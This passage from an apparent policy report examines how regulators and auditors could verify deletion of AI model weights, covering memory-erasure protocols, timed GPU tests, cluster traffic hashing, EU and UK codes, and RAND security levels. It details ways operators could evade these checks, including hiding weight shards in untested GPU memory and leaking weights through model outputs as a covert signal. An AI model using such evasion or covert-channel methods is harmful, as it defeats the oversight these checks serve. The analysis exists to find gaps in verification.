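*Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors* (Karame and Li, 2015) found that proofs of erasure still required considerable time and energy on old sensors, and proposed a more efficient version. Other researchers looked for ways to avoid sending the device enough data to fill its memory. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces this approach to a 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs.

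The verifier sends only a short random seed. The device uses it to compute a long series of values, called labels, and fills its memory with them. Each label depends on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for a few labels at random and expects quick answers. If the device has discarded some labels to save space, it has to recompute them and the labels they depend on, which should take too long.

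The 2011 protocol can erase the whole memory, but the computing it needs grows with the square of the memory's size. Going from 8 KB to 80 GB means ten million times more memory and 100 trillion times more computing. Karvelas and Kiayias greatly reduced the computing needed in 2014, but could guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. On an 80 GB GPU that would be 2.5 GB, and the other 77.5 GB could still hold almost any shard of a model's weights.

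All these protocols require the verifier to cut the device off from outside help. In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) questioned whether this was necessary and proposed timing the replies, so that an answer from a distant helper would arrive too late. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues (2024) developed timed protocols with formal proofs and a limit on the attacker's chance of success. In one, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory, then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it. Others use a seed and labels.

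Timing works only if any helper is farther from the verifier than the device is. That may be a fair assumption for a sensor in a field, but in a data centre the helper could be the next server in the rack.

Bursuc and colleagues also warn that a proof of erasure is not a tool for protecting erased data from advanced forensic techniques. It shows that the memory now holds random data, but a laboratory might still find traces of what it held before.

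### Seven protocols on three microcontrollers

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran the first comparison of these protocols on the same hardware. They used three small Texas Instruments chips of a kind used in household and industrial devices. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier and communicated with the chips over Bluetooth. The table gives the total time in seconds, using the fastest hash function for each chip.

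| Protocol | What the verifier sends | Memory it guarantees to erase | Works without isolation | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Full random data | All | No | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Short seed | All | No | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Short seed | 1/32 | No | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Karame and Li | Full random data | All | No | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
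| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Full random data | 90% | Yes | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, labels | Short seed | 90% | Yes | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter labels | Short seed | 90% | Yes | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was best in every case. The CC2652 is the fastest of the three chips, but it was slow with every protocol that sends the full random data. This is because its newer version of Bluetooth adds more work to each message. The quadratic protocol from 2011 did well because the memories were small.

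The protocols' guarantees also differ. The two protocols that erase everything by sending random data have no formal security proof. The 90% figure for the timed protocols is based on 71 timed questions and a one in 1,000 chance that a cheating device passes. Gil-Pons and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing 99% would take hundreds of questions.

These were tests of speed. The researchers erased only a fixed block of 2 to 8 KB of each chip's memory, because overwriting more risked destroying data the program was using. A working version would have to deal with that problem, which is more serious on a GPU.

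### The protocol on a GPU server

If the earlier example server, with 2 TB of main memory and 30 TB of flash, also had eight 80 GB GPUs, the verifier would have to fill all three kinds of storage in one test. If it filled only the GPUs, the server could move the weights to main memory and copy them back afterwards.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, call 100 gigabits per second a typical link speed at the edge of a data centre. That is 12.5 GB per second, so one GPU would take

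$$\frac{80\ \text{GB}}{12.5\ \text{GB/s}} = 6.4\ \text{seconds}$$

The table adds a slower and a faster link.

| Memory to fill | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU, 80 GB | 64 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Eight GPUs, 640 GB | 8.5 minutes | 51 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Main memory, 2 TB | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Flash, 30 TB | 6.7 hours | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
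| Whole server | 7.3 hours | 44 minutes | 11 minutes |

These times are minimums, because at the highest speed the drives may not be able to write as fast as the data arrives, and the server still has to compute the MAC. Even so, three-quarters of an hour is tolerable for a server that is changing hands. Filling a cluster of 1,000 such servers through a single 100 Gb/s link, however, would take 30 days. The seed protocols avoid that transfer, but the 2025 comparison included no tests of them on anything close to this size.

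The server could also send 1 TB of weights to a neighbour in 80 seconds over a 100 Gb/s link and fetch them back after the test. To prevent this, an inspector would have to unplug every cable except the verifier's, or test all the connected servers at once. The inspector would also have to open the case and check for an extra drive or a network card with its own memory, because the test assumes the verifier knows how much memory the server has.

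The drives would still need a purge command or destruction, because the random data does not reach their spare flash.

### A timed test on an H100

The closest experiment on a data-centre GPU, by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, aimed to detect secret use of a GPU for AI work rather than prove erasure. It was designed to work without trusting the GPU's firmware or its owner. In one test, the verifier places a 60 GB block of random data in the memory of an H100. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it sends a new random number, and the GPU has to return a hash that requires reading the block in a scattered order.

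The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the researchers moved the block from GPU memory to the server's main memory, and the response times for the two locations did not overlap. A language model with 72 billion weights left too little room in GPU memory for the whole block, and the delay made this detectable.

The test shows that a verifier can make a modern GPU hold a large block of useless data and detect when it doesn't. Monfared and colleagues call the result a statistical signal, not a cryptographic proof, and they give no rates for false alarms or missed cheating. In their model, the delay is proportional to the amount of data moved. If an operator moved only 1% of the block, the delay might be about 3.5 milliseconds, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary variations in timing.

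The test also leaves up to 20 GB unchecked when the verifier uses a 60 GB block on an 80 GB H100. Fifty such GPUs could hold a total of 1 TB in their unchecked memory.

### How 1% becomes a whole model

A small gap hardly matters on a sensor, because 1% of 644 KB is too little for much besides malware. On GPUs, the gaps add up. If 1% of each 80 GB GPU escapes the test, each can hide 0.8 GB, and the number of GPUs needed to hide 1 TB is

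$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{0.01 \times 80\ \text{GB}} = 1{,}250$$

A trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight would fit in that space. The pieces of the model would be useless during the test, but the GPUs could send them to one another as soon as it ended. If the protocol guaranteed erasure of only 90% of each GPU's memory, 125 GPUs would be enough to hold the model.

The test can't cover all of the device's memory, because the test program needs some of it to run. Perito and Tsudik's program used 200 bytes of working memory, or about 0.03% of the sensor's memory. The same share of an 80 GB GPU is 25 MB, so about 40,000 GPUs could together hide the model in untested memory. A GPU's driver and firmware probably need a larger share. Perito and Tsudik suggest including the working memory in the MAC, since the verifier can predict its contents. The contents would be much harder to predict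 for a GPU driver than for an 11 KB program.

Spot checks are less of a problem than they might seem. Suppose an operator hides 1 TB in memory that the test does cover, spread evenly over any number of 80 GB GPUs. If the verifier checks one random block on each GPU, it should expect

$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{80\ \text{GB}} = 12.5$$

failures, whether there are 1,250 GPUs or 100,000. The chance of seeing none is about four in a million. A verifier with limited time should therefore worry less about checking every block and more about which memory the test leaves out. To keep 100,000 GPUs from hiding even 1% of the model, it could leave out no more than 100 KB on each.

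### Copies made before the test

These protocols test only what a device holds at the moment of the test. Ordinary data can be copied without changing the original, so an operator can save the weights elsewhere and then pass the test without cheating. The protocol can show that the tested memory no longer holds the weights, but even with a faster link or a better proof, it cannot show that no copy exists.

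Proofs of erasure are therefore most useful when the concern is the device itself. Trujillo-Rasua gives the example of a device changing owners, where the old owner wants assurance that its data is gone and the new owner wants assurance that there is no malware. Similarly, a developer giving up a rented server could act as the verifier and make the cloud company's hardware prove that it is empty before the next customer arrives. The developer would still have to trust the company not to have kept a snapshot.

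A regulator that has ordered a developer to delete a dangerous model has a harder problem, because the developer itself has a motive to keep a copy. Proof of erasure would help the regulator only alongside evidence that no copy left the cluster beforehand.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to collect such evidence. They designed it to reveal undeclared AI work under a future international agreement, and it would also record weights on their way out. A device at the boundary of the cluster handles all traffic in four steps:

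1. It intercepts every packet (the small units in which networks send data) between the cluster and the outside world.
2. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the operator could choose freely, and sends the packets on at fixed times, so that the operator cannot hide messages in either.
3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The operator stores the contents. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether it fits the work the operator declared.

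The operator and the verifier do not have to trust the same processor. Passive splitters in the optical fibres give each a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. If 0.1% of the records were misreported, checking 3,200 random hashes would have a 96% chance of revealing it, however much traffic there was.

An operator could hardly send out 1 TB of weights openly under this system, but it could hide them in the model's answers. Language models choose words partly at random, and repeated runs can differ slightly, which leaves room for a secret signal. Cankaya and colleagues put it at about 0.1 bits per token even after checks. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is

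$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40\ \text{million bits per second}$$

At this rate, 1 TB would leak out in under three days. That rate assumes the worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the operator controls every answer. But a developer usually runs a model for months, so even a hundredth of that rate could be enough. The researchers expect the leak to shrink if developers make their models' outputs exactly repeatable.

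The record has other gaps. It begins only when someone installs the device, so it cannot show copies made earlier. It would also miss a drive carried out of the building, and Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring to others. The system also does not examine what stays in the cluster's memory, a gap that a proof of erasure could fill. If the recording had started before training and inspectors had controlled every drive, a final proof of erasure across the cluster would leave few places where a copy could exist.

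The archive itself would be one of those places. The operator has to keep everything the device hashed for as long as the agreement requires, so the archive would contain the weights if they entered the cluster through a monitored link. An agreement that required both the archive and the deletion of a model would need a rule for the archived copy, such as encrypting the archive with a key that the verifier helps to control.

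### Retained data in proposals for AI agreements

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips and what they are computing, with little about old data. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, including camera surveillance, chip registries and rerunning declared work. Proof of memory erasure is not one of the 34, although an inspector might use it as part of a wider category.

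Several proposals would inspect a chip's memory for reasons other than proving erasure. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the operator declared. A snapshot of the whole memory might also reveal an old model that the operator had not mentioned, but it would not reveal one stored on a drive. They also suggest using strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring it closely.

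Two papers develop the secure processor further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the processor issue receipts recording what data a chip processed and how. A chain of receipts could show which chips had ever used a model, and therefore which ones to check for leftover weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists confidential storage of the chip's data as a requirement, so that someone with scanning equipment could not read the data.

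*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats locating a model in memory as an open research problem. A verifier would need to confirm where the model and its data are, even if the operator had tried to disguise them. The report covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it does not cover a single server running a retained model.

Such a server would also be very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A trillion-parameter model can run on 16 H100s.

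Most of these methods do not exist yet as working hardware:

| Method | State of development | What it could show about old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of erasure | Tested on sensors and microcontrollers with up to 644 KB | The tested memory now holds something else |
| Timed test of GPU memory | Tested on an H100 with a 60 GB block | The GPU has no room for a large model during the test |
| Hashing a cluster's traffic | A design and a software simulation | Nobody sent the weights out openly through the recorded links |
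| Secure processor on each chip | A design | The chip's memory matches the declared work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Whether staff know of a copy |

Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a real link. They estimated that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the secure processor could be ready for testing in under two years, but expected most of the mechanisms they reviewed to need years of research.

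Whistleblower programmes and interviews require no new technology, and they are the only methods in the table that could reveal a copy on a drive in someone's safe. Baker and colleagues caution that both depend on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal those people are. One administrator could copy a model alone, whereas hiding a large training run takes many people.

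## What codes, laws and developers' own frameworks say about deleting weights

Most rules on securing model weights are about theft from working systems and contain much less about copies that a developer no longer needs. The EU's code of practice goes furthest by calling for a register of every device that stores weights, but it does not explain how to delete the weights or show that they have been deleted.

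### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is one chapter of a code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission says the chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, which have extra duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. According to the code's objectives, as reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial web edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined.

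Signatories must protect a model "until its parameters [weights] are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". A developer that withdraws a model from sale but keeps the files must therefore go on protecting them. The code sets no deadline for deletion. It also does not define "securely deleted", so a developer cannot tell from it whether overwriting a drive is enough or whether it must purge or destroy the drive.

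The duty can also end while copies still exist. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The release of Kimi K3 presumably exempted any weaker closed model, along with the old drives that held it. This is reasonable if a thief could download something better. But a model that is weaker overall might still be stronger in one dangerous subject, and the code gives no method for comparing models.

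An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased weights. Several of them affect leftover copies:

- The developer keeps "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored".
- It encrypts weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that guards keys.
- It decrypts weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents without power.
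- It uses confidential computing "as appropriate".
- It sets up alerts for anyone copying weights to a device that it does not manage.

The rule on decryption would do the most to reduce leftover weights. The inference server described earlier would break it by default because vLLM stores the model's files unencrypted. A developer that followed the rule strictly would have only encrypted weights on its retired drives, so it could rely on cryptographic erase. It would also need to clear the key from the TPM, which usually sits on the server's motherboard. Otherwise, the buyer of a complete server could get both the encrypted drives and the key.

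The register covers only places where weights are currently stored, so a developer could remove a drive from the list as soon as someone deleted the files, even though old data might remain in the drive's spare flash. The code requires signatories to keep some documents for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Those documents describe the model's architecture, testing, safety measures and use in other systems, but do not include the register.

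Signatories can replace any measure in the appendix with another that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the replacement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The register's objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". An auditor could reasonably argue that a developer with a missing drive has not met it.

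It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a missing drive as an incident. Under the code, unauthorised access to weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days of knowing, or suspecting "with reasonable likelihood", that their model was involved. But a developer that loses a drive may not know what was on it or whether anyone has read it, so poor records could reduce what it has to report.

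### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but it applies to AI systems of all kinds. After a public consultation, the UK government added a principle on the end of a system's life, with two provisions:

- An organisation that transfers or shares ownership of a model must "securely dispose of these assets".
- An organisation that decommissions a model must "securely delete applicable data and configuration details".

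The second provision does not mention weights, although "applicable data" could include them. More importantly, both provisions apply only when a model changes owner or goes out of use. Many leftover copies appear while the model is still in use, for example when a drive fails or an operator reassigns a server. A developer could follow both provisions without considering those copies.

The code also requires a "comprehensive inventory" of assets and "proportionate protections" for confidential weights. A careful developer could use the inventory to track every copy of the weights, but the code doesn't require a list of devices, a method of erasure or a certificate, and it leaves details to a separate implementation guide. It uses "sanitisation" to mean checking and cleaning data and inputs, not erasing drives.

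ETSI (2025), a European standards body, turned the UK code into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The standard's two provisions on disposal are almost identical to the UK code's. AI News' *Meeting new ETSI standard AI security* describes them as preventing leaks through "discarded hardware or forgotten cloud instances", though the provisions mention neither. WiredGov reported in January 2026 that the UK would update its code to match the standard, which is unlikely to change much about disposal since the wording is already so close.

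### Advice from security agencies

In May 2025, the NSA (2025) and agencies from allied countries published an information sheet on securing the data that AI systems use. According to Verity Systems' *New NSA-Led AI Report Recommends Secure Data Erasure for Retired Storage Devices*, the sheet tells organisations to erase retired storage devices securely and refers them to NIST SP 800-88. Verity sells erasure equipment, so it has a reason to emphasise this advice. Still, the sheet is more specific than the EU and UK codes because it refers to SP 800-88, which distinguishes between methods and includes a sample certificate.

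But the sheet is not aimed at AI developers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes the main audience as organisations that use AI in their daily work. In *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, names defence companies, US federal agencies, and the owners of national security systems and critical infrastructure, and only encourages them to follow the sheet. An AI developer with defence contracts might be among them.

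It also concerns data used to "train and operate" AI systems. This arguably includes weights, since no model can operate without them. Whether weights count as data mainly affects which drives an organisation decides to erase, because erasing a whole drive removes any weights on it, however they are classified.

### RAND's security levels

RAND, which does not set rules, described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, in a 2024 report on securing weights and estimated what a developer would need to withstand increasingly capable attackers. SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve it.

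One of RAND's main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because a thief can steal a less secure extra copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. RAND also warns that spending more on defending against one kind of attack does not make up for neglecting another, so excellent network security would not protect a discarded drive. Hogan Lovells lists electronic waste disposal among the physical routes to a model's weights.

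Some SL5 measures would make old copies easier to control. Weights would sit on a completely isolated network, with rules that stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Staff would inspect devices regularly. Encryption keys would have no backup recovery method, which would make cryptographic erase more reliable, but accidentally losing a key would also mean losing the model.

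SL5 exempts copies in production use from the isolated network. These copies are on the servers that answer customers' questions, and a popular model may have hundreds of them. SL5 would therefore reduce stray copies in research and storage more than on these servers, which are the machines most likely to leave weights behind.

The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, but others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. The number of people matters for disposal too, because each person with full access can create another copy that someone has to find later.

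A later RAND report applies five similar security levels to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, and lists 44 ways of attacking them. RAND says these insights are harder to protect than weights because they are more spread out. A retired research server might hold code and test results that reveal them, so deleting only the weights could leave secrets on its drives.

### What developers have published

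RAND describes developers' frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as matching a model's capabilities and risks to a set of safety requirements. The security measures developers published in 2025 mostly concerned systems in use. Anthropic described limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. OpenAI listed regular independent security audits among its controls. Google DeepMind stated its security targets in terms of RAND's levels, and Meta said it would restrict access to its riskiest models to a small group. A developer could take all these measures without erasing its drives before selling them.

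A brief search found no public statement from any of the four about how it clears weights from memory, counts its copies or disposes of drives that held them. This is only weak evidence that they have no such procedures, because a developer may leave out the details for security and the companies revise their frameworks often. By signing the EU code, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also committed to its register or to an alternative that achieves the same objective.

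*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with leading AI companies' public documents and collects the relevant passages for each measure. Someone could do the same for weight disposal alone. That would show what developers have promised, but an auditor would have to see their records to know what they do.

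### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor would need four things:

1. A register of every device that has ever held plaintext weights, with its serial number, the model and the dates. A device would stay on the register after someone deleted the files.
2. A disposal certificate for each device that has left service.
3. A random sample of erased drives to read.
4. A log of the encryption keys that the developer has destroyed, showing which drives each key unlocked and whether any backups existed.

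Suppose a developer has shut down a large cluster. Invoices show that 10,000 drives of 3.84 TB each entered service, and the developer has certificates for 9,940 of them, or 99.4%. The other 60 drives could still store 230 TB, enough for 147 copies of Kimi K3.

Splitting the model across several drives would not help much at this scale. If every server had spread the same files over eight drives in the same way, a thief would need one drive from each of the eight positions, though not all from the same server. The chance that 60 drives lost at random include all eight positions is about

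$$1 - 8 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{60} \approx 99.7\%$$

The 60 drives would probably go to different buyers, so one thief might never get them all. But the calculation shows that a developer shouldn't dismiss a 0.6% gap as a rounding error.

If the auditor picks 300 certificates and confirms that each is genuine, the check will not find the 60 missing drives, because they have no certificates. Picking 300 drives from the invoices and asking for their certificates gives about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the missing drives. Comparing both lists in full is better, and a computer can do it in seconds. The starting list should come from the manufacturers' invoices, since the developer's own list would omit any drive the developer forgot to register.

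Suppose the full comparison leads to these explanations for the 60 drives:

| Explanation | Drives | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Still in a storeroom | 30 | The auditor sees each drive and reads its serial number |
| Returned to the manufacturer under warranty | 14 | A record that someone erased the drive before sending it |
| Listed on a certificate under another serial number | 9 | The manufacturer's record linking the two numbers |
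| No explanation | 7 | The register and the key log |

The storeroom drives aren't lost, but they still need erasing. The warranty returns could be more serious, since failed drives are hard to erase. Morgan Stanley's records show that serial number mismatches happen.

The auditor then checks the register for the last seven drives. Suppose it shows that four only ever held encrypted weights, and the key log shows that the developer has since destroyed every copy of their keys. The auditor can treat those four as harmless. The other three held plaintext weights, and together they have room for seven copies of Kimi K3. But if the servers split each model across eight drives, the three would hold at most three-eighths of each model. The auditor should report that three drives with plaintext weights are missing, which is more useful than reporting that 99.4% of the drives have certificates.

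The auditor can also test whether the certificates are true by reading a sample of drives, but only those the developer erased for reuse, since the destroyed ones no longer exist. If one in 100 of the erased drives still had readable data, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Neither these records nor an attestation report would reveal a copy that an employee made on a private drive. The auditor could look for signs of one in the alerts that the EU code requires, but a dishonest administrator might be able to switch the alerts off. If the developer rents its servers, most of the drives belong to a cloud company, so the auditor would also need that company's records.

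### Confidential audits and public disclosure

Developers have good reason to keep most of this confidential. A detailed public account would show thieves which contractor collects the drives, where they are held and which step fails most often. RAND accepts that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share, and its SL4 measures include deciding which details of the weights' protection are sensitive. An auditor working in confidence can also see serial numbers and contracts that no developer would publish.

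The EU code is similar. The AI Office receives the developer's full report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public summary can omit anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Critics can reply that outsiders must then trust an auditor whom the developer usually chooses and pays. RAND itself warns that one security team's unusual view could have consequences far beyond its company. When audits are confidential, fewer people can notice mistakes such as Morgan Stanley's failure to read the certificates.

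An audit's scope matters as much as its result. Readers can tell that Amazon's audit left out the Bedrock models only because Amazon published the scope. If a developer announced only that it had "passed an independent security audit", the public could not tell whether the auditor had examined any retired drives.

The critics seem right about scope and totals. A developer could publish what the auditor examined, which erasure standard applied, and what share of retired drives was unaccounted for, without telling a thief where any drive was. It might prefer percentages, because the total number of drives would reveal the size of its data centres. It could also finish searching for missing drives before publishing, so that buyers wouldn't be prompted to look for them.

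### Which outside reviewers would check disposal

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents from developers and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A request for documents could include the register, but an evaluation of a model's behaviour would not normally involve the old drives that stored it.

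The EU code also provides for regular independent security reviews, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate" and as appropriate to the risk. A developer that trusts its own security team could presumably do without them. The reviews check whether security measures meet the developer's goal, so they could cover disposal, but the code doesn't require them to.

ETSI recommends that developers use independent security testers. They test a system before it goes into use, long before anyone retires its hardware.

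California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not mention disposal or require an outside audit. Developers can redact details for security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore have a section on disposal that the public cannot read.
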